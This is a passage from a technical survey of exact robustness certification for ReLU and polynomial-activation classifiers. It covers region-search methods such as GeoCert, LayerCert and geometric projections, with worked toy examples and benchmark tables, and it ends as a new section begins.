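| none (start) | 0 | first unit on | x₁ = 0 (0.2), x₂ = 0 (0.3), boundary x₁ = 1 (0.8) |
| x₁ = 0, lower half | 0.2 | both off | x₂ = 0, left half (0.361) |
| x₂ = 0, from x₁ = 0 to 1 | 0.3 | both on | x₁ = 0, upper half (0.361), boundary x₁ + x₂ = 1 (0.778) |
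| x₂ = 0, left half | 0.361 | second unit on | boundary x₂ = 1 (1.315) |
| x₁ = 0, upper half | 0.361 | none | none |
| boundary x₁ + x₂ = 1 | 0.778 | search ends | |

The origin is the nearest point to the input on both facets at distance 0.361. The search ends at (0.75, 0.25), in the region where both units are on. The input's own region also contains a piece of the boundary, 0.8 away. Singla and Feizi's simplex certificate amounts to stopping the search at the first facet.

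The queue must use the distance to each facet, which can be larger than the distance to the hyperplane that contains it. At (0.2, 0.3) in network B, the line 1 − x₁ + x₂ = 0 is 0.778 away, but its nearest point is (0.75, −0.25), where the second unit is off and the boundary doesn't follow this line. The nearest boundary point is (1, 0), at distance 0.854. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* gives the hyperplane formula as the distance to the boundary within a region, but this is correct only if the nearest point of the hyperplane lies in that region. GeoCert computes the exact distance to each facet by solving a linear program for the L-infinity norm or a quadratic program for the L2 norm.

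### Why the first boundary facet is the nearest

Suppose the search removes a boundary facet at distance r from the queue, but the nearest boundary point q is closer than r. The facet containing q can't be in the queue, because the search would have removed it first. So q belongs to a region that the search hasn't opened.

The straight line from the input to q begins in an opened region and ends in an unopened one. It must leave the opened regions through a facet still in the queue, at a point no farther from the input than q. That facet's distance is then less than r, so the search should have removed it before the boundary facet. This contradiction shows that q can't exist.

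The same argument shows that the distances of the facets removed from the queue never decrease. Each distance is a lower limit on the robustness radius, so a user can stop the search at any time and keep a valid certificate. Boundary facets in the queue give upper limits. In network A, the search starts with a lower limit of 0.2 and an upper limit of 0.8. Opening the region where both units are on reduces the upper limit to 0.778.

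The upper limit also reduces the work. A region can have as many facets as the network has units, but GeoCert can skip any facet whose hyperplane doesn't enter the ball around the image with the upper limit as its radius, and any unit that is stable in that ball. To get a good upper limit early, Jordan and colleagues run a gradient attack from several random points near the image and bisect from each adversarial example back towards the image.

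### Putting the margin into the queue

With distance alone, GeoCert has to open every region that enters the ball up to the true radius, including regions where the network strongly favours the original class. Jordan and colleagues therefore offer a second way to order the queue. For a point y, they add the distance from the input x to a Lipschitz estimate of the distance still to go:

‖x − y‖ + the smallest value of (lead of c over rival j at y)/Kⱼ,

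where Kⱼ is a Lipschitz constant of the lead over rival j. Each facet's place in the queue depends on the lowest value of this sum on the facet.

This order still gives the exact radius. Moving a distance s farther from the input along a straight line raises the first term by s and lowers the second by at most s, so the sum never falls and the argument about the line to q still holds. On the decision boundary, the lead over some rival is zero, so the second term is zero and the lowest value on a boundary facet is the facet's distance from the input.

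When there is only one rival, the sum at the input is g(x)/K, the radius that the Lipschitz test certifies. The search starts with this radius as its lower limit, which in network A, where K is √2, is 0.566 instead of zero. The facet x₁ = 0 now has the value 0.2 + 1/√2 = 0.907, since the margin there is 1. The facet x₂ = 0 has the value 0.778, attained at (0.5, 0), where the line to the nearest boundary point crosses it. The search removes this facet first, opens the region where both units are on and finds the boundary at 0.778. It opens two regions instead of four.

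The drawback is that each facet may need a separate optimisation for every rival class. The saving also depends on a small enough Lipschitz constant, because a very large one makes the second term almost zero.

### GeoCert's results in 2019

Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on small fully connected networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7. They compared it with mixed-integer programming and with Fast-Lip, which certifies a radius from an estimated Lipschitz constant. The table shows averages over 128 MNIST images.

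| Network | Norm | Fast-Lip's lower limit | Exact radius | GeoCert's time | Mixed-integer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 units, three layers | L-infinity | 0.136 | 0.191 | 1.30 s | 0.95 s |
| 70 units, three layers | L2 | 1.289 | 1.555 | 4.79 s | 4.03 s |
| 40 units, two layers | L-infinity | 0.132 | 0.187 | 4.03 s | 0.69 s |
| 40 units, two layers | L2 | 1.319 | 1.607 | 21.85 s | 5.83 s |

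Fast-Lip took about a hundredth of a second, but its lower bounds were about 29 per cent below the exact distance in the L-infinity norm and 18 per cent below it in the L2 norm. Mixed-integer programming found the same exact radii as GeoCert and was faster in every case.

GeoCert took longer on the network with fewer units because it had to open more regions. In a separate test on 50 images, GeoCert opened an average of 5.1 regions in the 70-unit network and 25.6 in the 40-unit one when it ordered the queue by distance alone. The Lipschitz order reduced these averages to 4.2 and 15.3. The reduction was largest for a 40-unit network trained on all ten digits, where the average fell from 90.3 to 27.5.

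These counts are tiny compared with the 2^70 conceivable on/off patterns of 70 units. Even when Jordan and colleagues enlarged the ball to contain every valid image, they put the number of regions at no more than about 73. Training probably helped keep the number low, since it penalised large weights and so tended to leave many at or near zero. The result doesn't predict how many regions a larger or differently trained network would have.

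GeoCert's main advantage was the lower limit on the distance that it provides during the search. On a network with three layers of 20 units, neither exact method finished within five minutes per image. Jordan and colleagues list the L2 limits each method had proved by then for five random images. GeoCert's ranged from 1.356 to 2.499, while the mixed-integer programming limits were all 1.0 or 2.0. But the mixed-integer method tried only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it could not have produced a limit of 1.5 even if that was easy to prove. A finer grid of radii would have made the comparison fairer.

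The exact radii also show how much attacks can overestimate the distance to the boundary. On small networks, the smallest changes found by GeoCert were on average 31.6 per cent shorter, in the L2 norm, than those found by Carlini and Wagner's attack. The attack's changes were therefore about 46 per cent longer than necessary.

### Searching layer by layer

GeoCert treats all creases alike, although creases from later layers only subdivide the regions made by earlier layers. The LayerCert algorithm, introduced in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020), uses this structure to avoid repeated work. It keeps a queue of regions at different levels of detail. A first-level region fixes which units are active in the first layer only, a second-level region does so for the first two layers, and so on.

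1. Remove the nearest region from the queue. Stop if it is at least as far away as the nearest boundary point found so far.
2. If the region fixes the units of every layer, find the nearest boundary point in it.
3. Otherwise, take the point of the region nearest to the input, and add the next-level region that contains this point. Its distance is the same, so it needs no new calculation.
4. In either case, add the region's neighbours at the same level, meaning those that differ in one unit of its last layer and agree in all earlier layers. Return to step 1.

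One of Lim and colleagues' examples has the same first layer as network A, followed by a second-layer unit that switches where ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) = 1. This unit's crease cuts the half-line x₂ = 0, x₁ > 0 into two facets at (1, 0). GeoCert computes a separate distance to each facet. LayerCert needs only the distance to the first-level region beyond the half-line, which it can calculate without considering the second layer.

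Lim and colleagues prove that LayerCert never requires more work than GeoCert when both use the same convex distance, apart from cases with exact ties. Each optimisation problem in LayerCert can be matched to its own problem in GeoCert, which has the same constraints and possibly more.

The layers also make it possible to discard many regions at once. If interval bounds show that the margin is positive throughout a first-level region, LayerCert drops it together with all its subdivisions. A second addition uses the linear lower bound from CROWN. The boundary can only lie where this bound is zero or negative, so the search can start at the nearest such point. In network A, suppose an attack has shown that the L-infinity radius is at most 0.6. CROWN's bound on that ball is about

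0.508 − 0.667x₁ − 0.25x₂,

which is positive up to a distance of 0.491 from the input. The search can start there, close to the true radius of 0.55. It can also ignore the facet at x₁ = 0 below the horizontal axis, because the bound is positive everywhere on it.

Lim and colleagues compared the algorithms on 12 networks with two to five hidden layers, again using the digits 1 and 7. They used 100 images per network and stopped each search at an L-infinity radius of 0.3 or after 1,800 seconds. The table gives the average number of linear programs and average time for four of the networks. The last column includes both additions.

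| Hidden layers | GeoCert, distance | GeoCert, Lipschitz | LayerCert, basic | LayerCert, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 units | 488 (22.9 s) | 183 (11.1 s) | 228 (8.6 s) | 117 (5.8 s) |
| 3 of 20 units | 3,298 (212 s) | 1,055 (90 s) | 1,618 (63 s) | 613 (23 s) |
| 5 of 30 units | 393 (96 s) | 216 (70 s) | 177 (22 s) | 117 (14 s) |
| 3 of 50 units | 1,567 (410 s) | 924 (317 s) | 3,132 (240 s) | 1,844 (128 s) |

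Across all 12 networks, full LayerCert was about 2 to 6.5 times as fast as GeoCert with the Lipschitz order. On the network with three layers of 50 units, LayerCert solved more programs than GeoCert. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because every method timed out on some images, and a faster method solves more programs before the time limit.

In the L2 norm, the differences in time were sometimes much larger, partly because of the solvers. With four layers of 50 units, the average time fell from 279 to 5.4 seconds, while the number of programs fell only from 106 to 45. The two faster solvers often failed on these quadratic programs, and a much slower one then had to solve them. The number of programs is therefore a better measure of how much work the layer-by-layer search saved.

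These experiments compare only methods that search regions in order of distance. Lim and colleagues left a detailed comparison with branch and bound to later work, so their results don't show that LayerCert was, even in 2020, the fastest exact method.

### Later uses of the region search

Branch and bound has since become the usual method for large networks. GeoCert and LayerCert were tested on networks with at most 200 units, whereas competition verifiers now handle some networks with millions of parameters. These verifiers normally check a fixed radius, so *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses a search similar to bisection to choose radii for its test problems. A faster successor to GeoCert also checks a fixed radius, and it projects onto hyperplanes instead of solving GeoCert's optimisation problems.

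Moving from region to region is also useful for more than finding the nearest boundary point. In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) visit every region in a bounded area, again layer by layer, to check robustness and other properties. They find a region's neighbours by reversing one of its inequalities at a time and testing whether any points satisfy the new set. One of their networks, with two inputs and 20 units, had 91 regions within a square, and the region they examined had only four neighbours. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same kind of search to explain a network's decisions.

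*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses GeoCert to prove fairness when a company wants to keep its model secret but must show a customer that a decision was fair. It defines a decision as fair if the model gives the same label to every person whose non-sensitive features are within distance ε of the customer's, whatever their sensitive features, such as gender. FairProof fixes the sensitive features at each possible combination of values in turn, runs GeoCert on the remaining features, and reports the smallest radius.

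The company then issues a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a calculation is correct which doesn't reveal the secret data behind it. This proof covers each step of the search:

- The first region contains the customer's data.
- Each distance is correct.
- Each newly opened region shares the removed facet and differs in one unit.
- Each removed facet was the nearest in the queue.
- The last facet is on the decision boundary.

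Proving the solution of a quadratic program in this way would take too much computation, so FairProof uses the distance to each facet's hyperplane. This can only make the reported radius too small. For network B it would report 0.778 instead of 0.854.

The reduction from fairness to robustness has a gap, however. If a network has one sensitive feature s, equal to 0 or 1, and its margin is 1 − 2s, then its label depends only on s, which makes it as unfair as possible under this definition. But with s fixed at either value, the margin is constant, so GeoCert finds no boundary at any distance. The crossing theorem doesn't apply, because s jumps from 0 to 1 without taking the values in between. A valid certificate also needs a check that the customer's label is the same for every combination of sensitive feature values, and FairProof's published pseudocode doesn't include one.

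FairProof's networks had two hidden layers with at most ten units in total. On a German credit dataset, producing a proof averaged about 1.17 minutes per customer, and the proof was 43.5 kilobytes. Checking a proof took seconds. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the number of facets may make the method impractical for very large models. The method also needs a preparatory step that finds a point in every region and on every facet.

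*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) avoids the region search by proving a different property. It bounds the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, using the network's weights and summary statistics about the groups. According to the paper, FairProof can handle networks with up to about 130 parameters, while FairZK produces a proof for one with 47 million in 343 seconds. FairZK's bound doesn't measure how close a particular customer is to the decision boundary, so it doesn't replace the individual certificate that FairProof was designed to give.

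## Checking a fixed radius with projections alone

GeoCert solves a linear or quadratic program for every facet it measures. Fast Geometric Projections (Fromherz et al., 2020) replaces each program with a formula for the distance to the whole hyperplane that contains the facet. The hyperplane is never farther away than the facet, so the search doesn't miss any region that the ball reaches. But the search may also find a tie between two classes outside the region where the tie formula holds. The method then returns "unknown", so it is sound but not complete.

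Within one activation region, the input of every unit and the lead of class c over every rival are linear functions, w·x + b. The L2 distance from x to the hyperplane where such a function is zero, and the projection of x onto it, are

|w·x + b|/‖w‖ and x − (w·x + b) w/‖w‖².

This is the same step that DeepFool takes, but the search applies it to every unit and every rival in each region it searches. To find w and b, it fixes the on/off pattern and multiplies each unit's input by 1 or 0 instead of applying the ReLU. Backpropagation through this fixed network gives w, and running the network on an input of zeros gives b. Neither calculation needs a point inside the region. A graphics processor can handle many hyperplanes at once, and processing 10 to 100 queue entries together made the search up to twice as fast on large examples.

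### The queue and the three verdicts

For an input x with label c and a radius ε, the search works as follows.

1. Record which units are on at x. For this pattern, compute the hyperplane where each unit switches and the hyperplane where c ties with each rival. Put those within ε of x in the queue.
2. If the queue is empty, return "robust". Otherwise take a hyperplane from it, choosing ties before switches.
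3. If the hyperplane is a tie, run the network on the projection of x onto it. Return "not robust" if the projection has another label or lies on the decision boundary, and "unknown" if it still has label c.
4. If the hyperplane belongs to a unit, switch that unit in the pattern. Unless the search has already visited the new pattern, compute its hyperplanes and add those within ε to the queue. Return to step 2.

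The search ends because there are finitely many patterns and it visits each at most once. If the projection of an image has pixel values outside the permitted range, it is not a valid adversarial example, and the search returns "unknown".

The first run uses network A, with input (0.2, −0.3) and a radius of 0.7. The lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, where the units switch, are 0.2 and 0.3 from the input, so the search crosses both and visits all four patterns.

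| Pattern | Line crossed to reach it | Tie | Distance to tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| first unit on | none (start) | x₁ = 1 | 0.8 |
| both off | x₁ = 0 | none | |
| both on | x₂ = 0 | x₁ + x₂ = 1 | 0.778 |
| second unit on | x₂ = 0, from "both off" | x₂ = 1 | 1.3 |

No tie is within 0.7, so the queue empties and the verdict is "robust". GeoCert gave 1.315 for the last distance because that piece of the boundary stops at x₁ = 0. The line containing it continues past x₁ = 0, and the nearest point on that line is 1.3 away.

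At a radius of 0.79, the tie at 0.8 is still out of range, but the one at 0.778 enters the queue when the search reaches the pattern with both units on. Both classes have the logit 1 at the projection, (0.75, 0.25), so the verdict is "not robust".

The third run uses network B, with input (0.2, 0.3) and a radius of 0.8. Both units are on at the input, and the tie 1 − x₁ + x₂ = 0 is 0.778 away. Projecting the input onto the tie gives (0.75, −0.25), where the second unit is off. The network's actual margin there is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so the label hasn't changed and the verdict is "unknown". The input is robust at this radius, since the nearest boundary point, (1, 0), is 0.854 away. At a radius of 0.9, the ball contains adversarial examples, but the search makes the same projection and again returns "unknown".

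Fromherz and colleagues expect such cases to be less common with many inputs, because random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In 784 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two such directions is typically about 1/28. A step of 0.25 towards a tie then changes the distance to another hyperplane by only about 0.009, so the projection is likely to stay in the region. But in network B, the tie is at 45 degrees to the line x₂ = 0, and the step to the projection lowers x₂ by 0.55. A trained network's hyperplanes aren't random, so only experiments can show how often the search is inconclusive.

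### Why "robust" is correct

A "not robust" verdict comes with a point in the ball where c no longer scores higher than every other label, so only a "robust" verdict needs a proof. Fromherz and colleagues suppose that the search has returned "robust" even though the ball contains an input p with another label, and derive a contradiction in three steps.

1. The straight line from x to p passes through a sequence of activation regions, each differing from the previous one in a single unit.
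2. The search visits all these regions. It starts in the first one. The line leaves each region through some unit's hyperplane, at a point within ε of x. The hyperplane is therefore also within ε, so the search puts it in the queue and later crosses it.
3. By the crossing theorem, the line contains a boundary point. The search must have examined the tie at that point, and after examining a tie it returns "not robust" or "unknown", never "robust".

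For step 3, the published proof says that the search examined this tie while exploring the region that contains p. But the crossing may lie in an earlier region. Take a network with one input and the margin

g(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 2).

The margin falls from 1 at x = 0 to −1 at x = 2 and then stays at −1. If the original input is 0.5 and p is 3, the region containing p has no tie. The line from the original input to p crosses the boundary at x = 1, in the same region as the original input.

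The theorem is still correct, because step 2 covers every region on the line, including the one with the crossing. The proof uses the region that the line passes through just before the margin's first zero. On the part of the line in this region before the zero, c leads every rival, and at the zero its lead over at least one of them disappears. This lead is a linear function that goes from positive to zero, so its gradient isn't zero and the tie is a hyperplane. The hyperplane passes through the crossing, which is within ε of x, so the search must have put it in the queue. With three or more classes, the proof has to use the first zero, because two rivals may tie with each other farther along the line, and the search computes only the ties that involve c.

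### When several units switch at once

Step 1 assumes that the line crosses one hyperplane at a time. In network A, the line from (0.2, −0.3) to the adversarial point (−0.8, 1.2) passes through the origin, where the first unit switches off and the second switches on. The regions before and after the origin differ in two units, so they can't be neighbours in the sequence.

The solution is to count a unit whose input is exactly zero as both on and off, as *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) does explicitly. The origin then belongs to all four regions, and the sequence can go through "both off" or "both on". Lim and colleagues prove that this always works for the hyperplanes of a single layer. Any two regions that share a point can be connected by switching one unit at a time, passing only through regions that also contain that point.

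In a deep network, the hyperplane of a later unit depends on which earlier units are on, but a similar argument works. Let q be the point on the line where several units switch, and suppose we change their states one at a time, starting with the earliest layer. A unit with input zero outputs zero whether it is on or off, so these changes don't alter any value in the network at q. When we change a unit, all earlier layers are already in the states they have just beyond q, so the formula for the unit's input is zero at q and nonzero just beyond it. Its hyperplane therefore passes through q, which is within ε of x, so the search crosses it.

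This argument doesn't require the creases to be in general position. It covers the network with margin ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where the region between the two switches is a single point. The search works with patterns and formulas, so the size of the region doesn't matter.

### Ties as adversarial examples

Fromherz and colleagues count ties as adversarial examples in their text, but their pseudocode tests only whether the projection's label differs from that of x. In network A at radius 0.79, the projection is an exact tie. If the program resolves ties in favour of the first class, the pseudocode returns "unknown", while the rule in the text gives "not robust". Such ties are typical, because a projection that lies in its own region is always a tie unless a third class scores higher there.

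Because the search counts ties as failures of robustness, it can return "not robust" even when no other class ever wins. For example, the margin ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is never negative, but with input 1 and radius 1.5, the search projects to x = 0, finds a tie and stops. A user who needs an input with a definite different label can move slightly past the projection and run the network again. In network A, the point (0.755, 0.255) has margin −0.01 and is 0.785 from the input, inside the ball of radius 0.79.

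### Reducing the number of unknown results

The basic search stops at the first inconclusive tie. A variant records the tie and continues until the queue is empty. If a later projection has another label or lies on the boundary, the verdict becomes "not robust". Otherwise it remains "unknown", even after the queue is empty.

For network B, this variant doesn't help at any radius. The three ties have projections (0.75, −0.25), (1, 0.3) and (0.2, −1), with actual margins of 0.25, 0.3 and 0.8, so all three keep the original label. The search returns "unknown" for every radius from 0.778 upwards, although the ball contains adversarial examples at every radius above 0.854. The nearest boundary point is a corner, and none of the projections lands on the boundary.

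Some unknown results come from patterns that no input produces. The earlier network with one input s has the margin h(s) = ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s) + 0.5, which is at least 0.5 everywhere. The first unit can't be off while the second is on, but the search doesn't check for this. Starting from s = −0.2 with a radius of 0.9, it crosses both switching points and reaches the impossible pattern. The formula for the margin there is 0.5 − s, which gives a tie at s = 0.5, within the radius at a distance of 0.7. The actual margin at that point is 1.5, so the search returns "unknown" for an input that is robust at every radius.

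A solver can settle these cases by checking whether the tie, the region and the ball share a point. Fromherz and colleagues propose linear programming, since the tie and the region's sides are linear. But an L2 ball is round, so an exact check in that norm requires a quadratic program like GeoCert's. For network B at radius 0.8, that program would show that both pieces of the boundary are 0.854 away, which proves the input robust. Adding a solver makes the method complete but slower, and the extra time depends on how many ties the projections leave undecided.

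*A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness* (2022) recommends a similar combination for systems already in use. Each input goes through an over-approximate check, then an under-approximate one, and then an exact check if neither has settled it. The first two checks need less computation and can settle many inputs.

### Speed and verdicts on 100 images per network

Fromherz and colleagues compared their method with GeoCert on 100 test images per network, using an L2 radius of 0.25. All the networks were adversarially trained. The time limit was 60 seconds per image, or 20 seconds for the two networks that distinguish only the digits 1 and 7. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of clothing. The verdicts are listed in the order robust, not robust, unknown, timeout. GeoCert has no "unknown" verdict.

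| Network | Projections, median time | Projections, verdicts | GeoCert, median time | GeoCert, verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7, layers of 10, 50 and 10 | 0.020 s | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0.675 s | 99, 0, –, 1 |
| Digits 1 and 7, 2 layers of 20 | 0.015 s | 99, 0, 1, 0 | 0.463 s | 99, 0, –, 1 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 | 0.029 s | 87, 6, 6, 1 | 4.839 s | 72, 2, –, 26 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 40 | 3.111 s | 50, 7, 16, 27 | over 60 s | 13, 12, –, 75 |
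| Fashion-MNIST, 3 layers of 20 | 0.035 s | 89, 4, 7, 0 | 5.916 s | 84, 8, –, 8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 layers of 40 | 1.528 s | 65, 3, 9, 23 | over 60 s | 0, 0, –, 100 |

On the MNIST network with layers of 20 units, GeoCert's median time was about 170 times that of the projection method. The faster method doesn't always settle many more images. On the smaller Fashion-MNIST network, it gave a definite answer for 93 images and GeoCert for 92, while on the larger one it settled 68 and GeoCert none. The medians also don't reflect the slowest cases. On the MNIST network with layers of 40 units, the projection method's median was about three seconds, but more than a quarter of the images timed out. Part of the speed comes from running the projections on a graphics processor, whereas linear programming solvers run on ordinary processors.

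On the MNIST network with layers of 20 units, mixed-integer programming settled 80 images, six more than GeoCert, and its median time was 48 seconds. It settled none on the other three ten-class networks.

On these four networks, the basic search returned "unknown" for 38 of 400 images. Emptying the queue reduced this number to 11, but raised "not robust" verdicts from 20 to 40 and timeouts from 51 to 58. At least half of the original "unknown" results therefore came from images that had an adversarial example within the radius. The number of "robust" verdicts stayed at 291, as it must. Emptying the queue roughly doubled the median time on the two larger networks and hardly changed it on the smaller ones.

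Fromherz and colleagues also ran Marabou. It doesn't support the L2 norm, so they gave it the largest L-infinity ball that fits inside the L2 ball, with a radius of 0.25/28, or about 0.009. Marabou's median times were about 1.4 to 100 times those of the projections, but it reached a verdict on every image. Its problem was easier, because the L-infinity ball is much smaller than the L2 ball.

Another comparison was with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. With 100,000 copies, it took about 4.5 seconds per image. It also changes the classifier's predictions, and its guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

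### Weaker results in the L-infinity norm

Only the formulas for the distance and the projection depend on the norm. In the L-infinity norm, the distance to a hyperplane is |w·x + b| divided by the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. Fromherz and colleagues found that the method improved less on solvers in this norm and returned "unknown" more often. They suspect two causes: solvers are faster here because the objective is linear and interval bounds are more useful, and the distance to a hyperplane may be a poorer substitute for the distance to the facet.

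Network B shows how large the second effect can be. In the L2 norm, the verdict is "unknown" even though the input is robust only at radii between 0.778 and 0.854. In the L-infinity norm, this happens at radii between 0.55 and 0.8.

### Dependence on training

Lim and colleagues give a general upper bound on the running time of geometric methods, proportional to the number of activation regions times the time needed to solve one convex program. Projections reduce the time per region but not the number of regions. They can increase the number of patterns the search visits, because a hyperplane may enter the ball when its facet doesn't. The number of regions is also difficult to predict. According to *Hyperlyve* (2026), counting them is #P-complete even for a network with one hidden layer, which makes it at least as hard as any NP problem. *Hyperlyve* nevertheless lists regions in parallel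 to prove that control systems are stable, and reports that this is much faster than analysing the network as a whole.

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the images but doesn't necessarily move the creases between regions, so the ball around a robust input can still contain many regions. Fromherz and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained with maximum margin regularization, which moves both the boundary and the creases away from the training images. The table compares the two kinds of training, with the search emptying the queue in every case. The verdicts are again in the order robust, not robust, unknown, timeout.

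| Network | Adversarial training, median time | Verdicts | Maximum margin, median time | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 | 0.029 s | 87, 10, 2, 1 | 0.063 s | 83, 10, 7, 0 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 40 | 6.166 s | 50, 14, 6, 30 | 0.064 s | 83, 10, 7, 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 layers of 20 | 0.036 s | 89, 9, 2, 0 | 0.048 s | 60, 31, 9, 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 layers of 40 | 2.910 s | 65, 7, 1, 27 | 0.037 s | 68, 27, 5, 0 |

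On the two larger networks, maximum margin training removed all the timeouts and made the search about 80 to 100 times as fast. It didn't speed up the search on the smaller networks, and it didn't always make a network more robust. On the smaller Fashion-MNIST network, the number of images with an adversarial example rose from between 9 and 11 to at least 31.

This training also made the search practical on a much larger network. With 1,024 hidden units, the search proved 93 images robust, found adversarial examples for 6 and left one undecided, with a median time of 0.29 seconds. GeoCert also ran faster on networks trained this way but still took about a hundred times as long as the projections, and mixed-integer programming timed out on nearly every image. Users can't assume similar speeds on an existing classifier unless its training kept the creases away from the data.

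### A lower bound instead of a verdict

A second algorithm by Fromherz and colleagues returns a lower bound on the robustness radius. It sorts the queue by distance and records the largest distance among the items it has removed so far. When it removes a tie, it stops and returns that distance. If the queue empties first, it returns the starting radius ε.

In network A with ε = 1, the search removes hyperplanes at distances of 0.2 and 0.3, then stops at the tie at 0.778. The projection lies on the true boundary, so the bound is exact. In network B, the search also returns 0.778, but the true radius is 0.854.

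Unlike GeoCert's distances, the removed distances can decrease. In network A, after crossing x₂ = 0 at distance 0.3, the search adds the line x₁ = 0 for the new pattern at distance 0.2, because it measures to the line and not to the facet on it, which is 0.361 away. The search can still safely use the largest removed distance as its bound, because by then it has visited every region closer than that. It can also stop at any time and return the current bound.

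Unlike the fixed-radius search, this algorithm must not examine ties first. If it did, in network A it would begin with the tie at 0.8 in the starting region and return 0.8, which is larger than the true radius of 0.778.

The lower-bound search can give useful results on networks too large for GeoCert. Fromherz and colleagues ran it for 60 seconds per image on three Fashion-MNIST networks and compared its bounds with those of FastLin, an early linear-bound method that CROWN later extended to other activation functions. The last column shows FastLin's bound as a share of the search's bound for the median image.

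| Network | Projections, mean bound | FastLin, mean bound | Median share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 500 | 0.124 | 0.078 | 33% |
| 5 layers of 500 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 69% |
| 3 layers of 1,000 | 0.083 | 0.021 | 4% |

FastLin was much faster, so it may still be the better choice when there are many images to certify. The projection bound was provably exact for only four images, three on the first network and one on the third, because the final projection was a true adversarial example. FastLin's bound was 4 to 15 per cent of the true radius for the three images on the first network and 0.8 per cent for the one on the third.

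## Networks with curved decision boundaries

Searching region by region works for ReLU networks because the boundary is flat inside each activation region. If the activation function is a polynomial such as t² or t³, every logit is a polynomial in the inputs, and a single polynomial equation describes the surface where two classes tie. There are no regions to search, but the surface is curved, so the distance to it can have many critical points, and an exact method has to find the nearest one.

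### Three critical points on a parabola

Take a network with two inputs, two classes and the margin

g = x₂ − x₁².

A network with three hidden units that square their inputs can have the parabola x₂ = x₁² as its decision boundary. The logit of the first class is ((x₂ + 1)² − (x₂ − 1)²)/4, which equals x₂, and the logit of the second is x₁². Points above the parabola belong to the first class. At the original input, (0, 1), the margin between the logits is 1.

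A *critical point* of the distance is a boundary point where the line from the input meets the boundary at right angles. On a smooth boundary the nearest point must be critical, because otherwise a small move along the boundary would shorten the distance. The step from the input to a critical point is therefore a multiple λ of the margin's gradient, (−2x₁, 1):

x₁ = −2λx₁, x₂ − 1 = λ, x₂ = x₁².

The first equation holds if x₁ = 0 or λ = −1/2, which gives three solutions.

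| Critical point | λ | Distance from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | 1 |
| (0.707, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.866 |
| (−0.707, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.866 |

A solver can easily stop at a solution that isn't the nearest boundary point. The gradient at (0, 1) points straight up, so a DeepFool step goes straight down and lands exactly on (0, 0), where all three equations hold. This point is at distance 1, and using that distance as the robustness radius would wrongly certify the ball of radius 0.9 around (0, 1). The ball contains the point (0.72, 0.5), which is 0.877 away and has a different label because its margin is −0.018.

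### The Euclidean distance degree

The number of real critical points depends on the input. From (0, 0.25), the same equations give x₁ = 0 or x₁² = −1/4, so only (0, 0) is real. There are still three complex solutions, since x₁ can also be i/2 or −i/2. *The Euclidean distance degree of an algebraic variety* (2013) defines the Euclidean distance degree, or ED degree, as the number of complex critical points for a generic input, leaving out points where the surface is singular, such as a cusp. Inputs are generic except for a set with zero volume. The parabola has ED degree 3, and the input (0, 0.5) is exceptional because its three critical points merge into one.

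An ellipse or a hyperbola has ED degree 4, but a circle has ED degree 2 because the line from the input through the centre meets it twice. *A Morse theoretic approach to non-isolated singularities and applications to optimization* (2020) notes that if the input is at the centre, every point of the circle is critical. A method that looks for isolated solutions then finds none. Shifting the input slightly fixes this and changes the distance to the boundary by no more than the length of the shift.

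The count also depends on the distance measure. *Euclidean Distance Degrees in Macaulay2* (2026) covers weighted distances, which give changes to some inputs more weight than changes to others. With unequal weights, the circle has degree 4, because rescaling the axes turns it into an ellipse.

### How the degree grows with the network

Alexandr and colleagues use the ED degree to measure how hard exact verification is for a given architecture. For a network with n inputs, one hidden layer of h units, activation tᵈ and generic weights, they prove that the degree is

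d (1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + … + (d − 1)^(m−1)), where m is the smaller of n and h.

With m squaring units, the degree is 2m. With m cubing units, it is 3(2ᵐ − 1), or 9, 21 and 45 for m = 2, 3 and 4. A digit classifier with 784 inputs and 60 squaring units therefore has degree 120, while the same network with cubing units has degree about 3.5 billion billion. Alexandr and colleagues conclude that the difficulty grows exponentially with width, but their formula gives exponential growth only when the activation has degree at least 3.

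In deep networks, the narrow layers affect the degree most. With three inputs and two hidden layers of squaring units, the degree is 52 if both layers have at least three units, and 12 if the second has only one. There is no formula for a layer of three units followed by a layer of two, but a numerical calculation gave 36. The order of the layers also matters. With cubing units, the degree was 333 for three units followed by two, and 81 for two followed by three. The second degree is lower because a first layer of two units makes the boundary depend on only two combinations of the inputs.

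Training can also lower the degree. Alexandr and colleagues trained a small quadratic network on XOR data (two inputs, with the class depending on whether their signs agree) and added a penalty that favours degenerate boundaries. The boundary moved from a hyperbola, which has degree 4, towards a pair of crossing lines. The pair has degree 2 because the only critical points are the projections onto the two lines.

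Most critical points are not real. For random, infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs n, the expected number of real critical points grows no faster than d^(n/2), while the ED degree grows like dⁿ. Having few real critical points doesn't make the search much shorter, because the method below has to follow the complex solutions too.

### Following every solution

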